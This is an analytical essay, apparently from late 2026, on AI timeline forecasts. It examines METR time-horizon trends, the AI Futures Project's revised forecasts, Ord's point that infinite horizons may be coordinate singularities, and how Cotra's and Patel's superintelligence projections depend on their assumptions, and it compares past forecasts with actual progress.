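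AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the old model at the end of December 2025, forecast a superhuman coder in December 2031. The super-exponential version of the old model, with median settings, had forecast one in January 2027. The five-year difference came more from better modelling than from new data. About two of those years came from a lower estimate of how much AI will help before it can do all the coding. New estimates of the horizon trend, slower growth in chips and staff, and the need for computing power to run experiments added about a year each.

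The forecast still depended on the shape of the curve. When the group's Daniel Kokotajlo replaced the super-exponential curve with an exponential one and changed nothing else, the predicted date for full automation of coding moved five years later, to 2034. With the faster doubling time of recent years, about four months, the exponential curve gave a date of 2030.

Forecasts then moved earlier as new data came in. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that Kokotajlo's median for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and the horizon he thought necessary for automated coding from three years to one. By November, the whole group had concluded from METR's findings at Anthropic that AI would probably make human AI researchers obsolete in 2027, unless companies deliberately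 slowed down. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress by as much as the *AI 2027* story had projected for five months later.

These dates refer to different milestones, so the changes are not all corrections of one forecast. Even so, a group that specializes in these forecasts moved its central dates by years, in both directions, within twenty months. The group has also become less confident in the method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which horizon would amount to full automation of coding, or whether any finite horizon would. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies.

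Long horizons are also becoming very hard to measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50 per cent horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are more than three and a half doublings apart, which is over a year of progress at four months per doubling. Kokotajlo had worried in December that METR might have to give up measuring horizons by 2027, just when people would most want to know whether the curve was heading for infinity.

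### Infinities that depend on the measure

Ord explains why the horizon going to infinity, even if forecasters could measure it perfectly, might mean much less than it seems to. His example is the mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure of how long a system runs before an error occurs.

Suppose a machine fails at 10 per cent of its attempts, and its failure rate falls by one percentage point a month. It makes 10 attempts per failure at the start, 20 after five months, 100 after nine and infinitely many after ten. Plotted over time, attempts per failure form a hyperbola with a singularity at month 10, even though the failure rate falls in a straight line to zero. The singularity means only that the machine has stopped making mistakes at this one task.

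Physicists call an infinity of this kind a coordinate singularity. Karl Schwarzschild's description of a black hole, published in 1916, had one at the event horizon, the boundary beyond which nothing can escape. Physicists took decades to establish that it came from the coordinates he had used. The singularity at the centre of the black hole remains in any coordinates.

Ord thinks the time horizon behaves somewhat like the mean time between failures. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of routine computer work in METR's test. The AI might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and another AI might do much harder computer work with much less computing power. An infinite 80 per cent horizon doesn't even require perfect reliability, only a success rate that levels off above 80 per cent as tasks get longer. Horizons could become infinite, which titotal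 had considered unreasonable, without the AI becoming infinitely intelligent.

Ord's theorem assumes that each generation of AI adds a finite gain to the horizon, but a single new model could make the horizon infinite if its success rate stopped falling on longer tasks. Ord doubts that such a model would make the generation time shrink rapidly, because the horizon measures how long an AI can keep working, not how fast it works.

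Some infinities remain after a change of measure. If a quantity grows without limit as it approaches some date, so does its logarithm. The singular quantity from the early table goes 2, 2.7, 4, 8 and becomes infinite in year 4. Its base-2 logarithm goes 1, 1.4, 2, 3 and also becomes infinite in year 4, as does the logarithm of that logarithm. By contrast, the quantity in the same table that squares itself each year (2, 4, 16, 256) stays finite at every date. Its base-2 logarithm grows exponentially (1, 2, 4, 8), and the logarithm of that grows linearly (0, 1, 2, 3).

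Whether growth counts as super-exponential depends on the scale, which was Chalmers's difficulty. But a true singularity on one scale is also a singularity on any other scale that grows without limit along with it. It disappears only on a scale with a ceiling, such as reliability, or on a broader scale that also counts abilities the AI still lacks. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, expects two popular measures to differ in this way. It thinks the time horizon will bend upward as effective compute grows, while the Epoch Capabilities Index will gain a constant number of points for each tenfold increase. For the same models, a chart of the time horizon would then show an approaching singularity, while a chart of the index would not.

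### Cotra's year

Cotra's projection of November 2026 builds on her estimate that AI must be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive for overall progress to have doubled. That estimate depends on her assumptions about training compute, computing for experiments and the supply of easy ideas. To project superintelligence within a year, she also assumes that better AI keeps speeding up the research that improves it. The projection also depends on METR's result for well-specified tasks holding for AI progress generally, and on AI having caused the increase.

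Her method magnifies any error in METR's estimate, because research labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up in software. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. If software and training compute contribute equally to progress, 1.3 implies about 2.6 times as much labour at first and 3 implies 25 times as much. The labour required also depends on software's share of progress. With equal shares, doubling overall progress takes three times the software progress and nine times the labour. If nearly all progress comes from software, as Kaplan's account of Anthropic suggests, it takes twice the software progress and four times the labour.

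Cotra defines a tenfold uplift as researchers getting as much done as if they could think, read, type and do everything else ten times as fast. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less. The twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported may be too high. In the spring of 2026, when they reported a fourfold gain, Todd cited an outside estimate of 1.6. If the twelvefold figure is too high by the same proportion, the real gain is about fivefold.

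A forecast of superintelligence within a year depends most on the choice of curve. If progress runs at twice the old pace, next year brings two years' worth of progress, which would be remarkable but far from an explosion. Getting much more requires the pace to keep rising. Suppose it doubles again whenever AI has made another N years' worth of progress, measured at the old pace. The first N years' worth takes N/2 years, the next takes N/4, then N/8, and the infinite series takes N years. The explosion therefore takes one year if N is 1 and four years if N is 4, and it doesn't happen if the pace stops doubling.

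This is the 10 per cent rule with a different percentage, and nobody has measured N. Cotra calls the one-year result a naive extrapolation and says it depends on the acceleration compounding. The available evidence doesn't establish that it will. In the rough check based on Anthropic's staff surveys, the feedback loop was too weak to sustain itself, though the margin of error was wide.

### Patel's forecast for 2030

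A week after Cotra, Patel published a longer range. He expects superintelligence by 2030 and thinks 2027 is plausible. Early in 2026, he would probably have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. He defines it as AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, a much lower bar than Chalmers's.

Patel relies more on an account of how AI research works than on a curve. Ord has pointed out that AI systems now prove theorems but show very little sign of asking deep new questions. Patel replies that they solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and that AI research needs it even less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand, while an AI company mostly wants to know which training method gives a better model. He argues that much of AI research is persistently combining known ideas from neighbouring fields. An AI researcher he knows thinks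 people could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

He also cites Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26 per cent of the company's AI research work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. That is a very large rise, but a share cannot exceed 100 per cent, so its growth rate is of little use for predicting what comes afterwards.

Patel's argument is better at explaining why AI might soon do most AI research than at predicting when superintelligence will arrive. For that prediction, he has to assume that automated research would produce a great deal of progress in a single year. Whether it would depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find, and his comparison with mathematics doesn't settle that.

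### The forecasters' record

The recent record of AI forecasts is a good reason not to dismiss such dates just because they sound extreme. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with eighteen months of actual progress. Superforecasters, the people with the best record of predicting world events, and the general public were among those who underestimated AI progress most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they expected in six months typically took between six and eighteen months.

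| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 94% by September 2026 |
| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters | Reached in April 2026 |
| $90 billion in annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
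| AI solves an open problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054 | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers | September 2026 |

Todd was more bullish than most, but gave only a 7 per cent chance that the mathematical breakthrough would come by the end of 2027. He explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a result halfway between it and the older trend. These forecasts were too low because the faster trend continued. He also says he misread percentages. On a test where progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2 to 4 per cent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20.

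The errors went in both directions. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median forecasts for the end of 2025 were mostly good. Forecasters expected 40 per cent on FrontierMath, and the best model scored 40.7. They made one large error, underestimating the score on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, by 20 percentage points.

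*AI 2027* has done well by comparison. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the story's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75 per cent. A reader who took the story literally would have expected progress somewhat too early, but most people who dismissed it expected progress much too late. This doesn't confirm the 10 per cent rule, because the comparison covers only the early part of the story, before the curves separate.

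### Which extrapolations deserve trust

A year of data on the time horizon ruled out the slower trend but could not distinguish between the two faster ones. The horizon passed three hours about a year after *AI 2027* came out, while doubling every seven months would have given about 50 minutes. Three hours is close to both of the faster curves in the first table, and METR revised its test in the meantime. Either curve would have given a good forecast for 2026, but their forecasts for 2028 differ by a factor of thousands.

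A sensible rule of thumb from AI Futures Project is that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. The faster growth in time horizons began in 2024, so the rule supports forecasts to about 2029. The acceleration at Anthropic began around October 2025, so the rule supports forecasting roughly one more year at double the old pace.

Stating the mechanism behind a trend helps because it shows what would have to stay true for the trend to continue. The revenue of the leading AI companies was about $20 billion at the end of 2025 and was growing about fourfold a year. Extrapolating that growth without considering customers gives $100 trillion around the end of 2031, roughly the size of the whole world economy. This curve is an ordinary exponential, so a forecast can be unreasonable even if it contains no singularity. Cotra's argument specifies its mechanism better,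 because each step refers to something a company could measure, such as the supply of chips for experiments.

A forecast should also hold under a different curve and a different measure. Every curve in the first table implies that AI will be considerably better at research tasks in a year's time, and scores on the capability indexes and OpenAI's pretraining loss support this forecast. The forecast of an infinite time horizon in 40 months fails both tests, because titotal's other curve fits as well without it and a chart of reliability would show only a line approaching 100 per cent. The date of superintelligence is still too sensitive to assumptions to trust. In the simple version of Cotra's compounding, changing N moves the date by years, and no one yet knows whether N is one, four or too large to matter.
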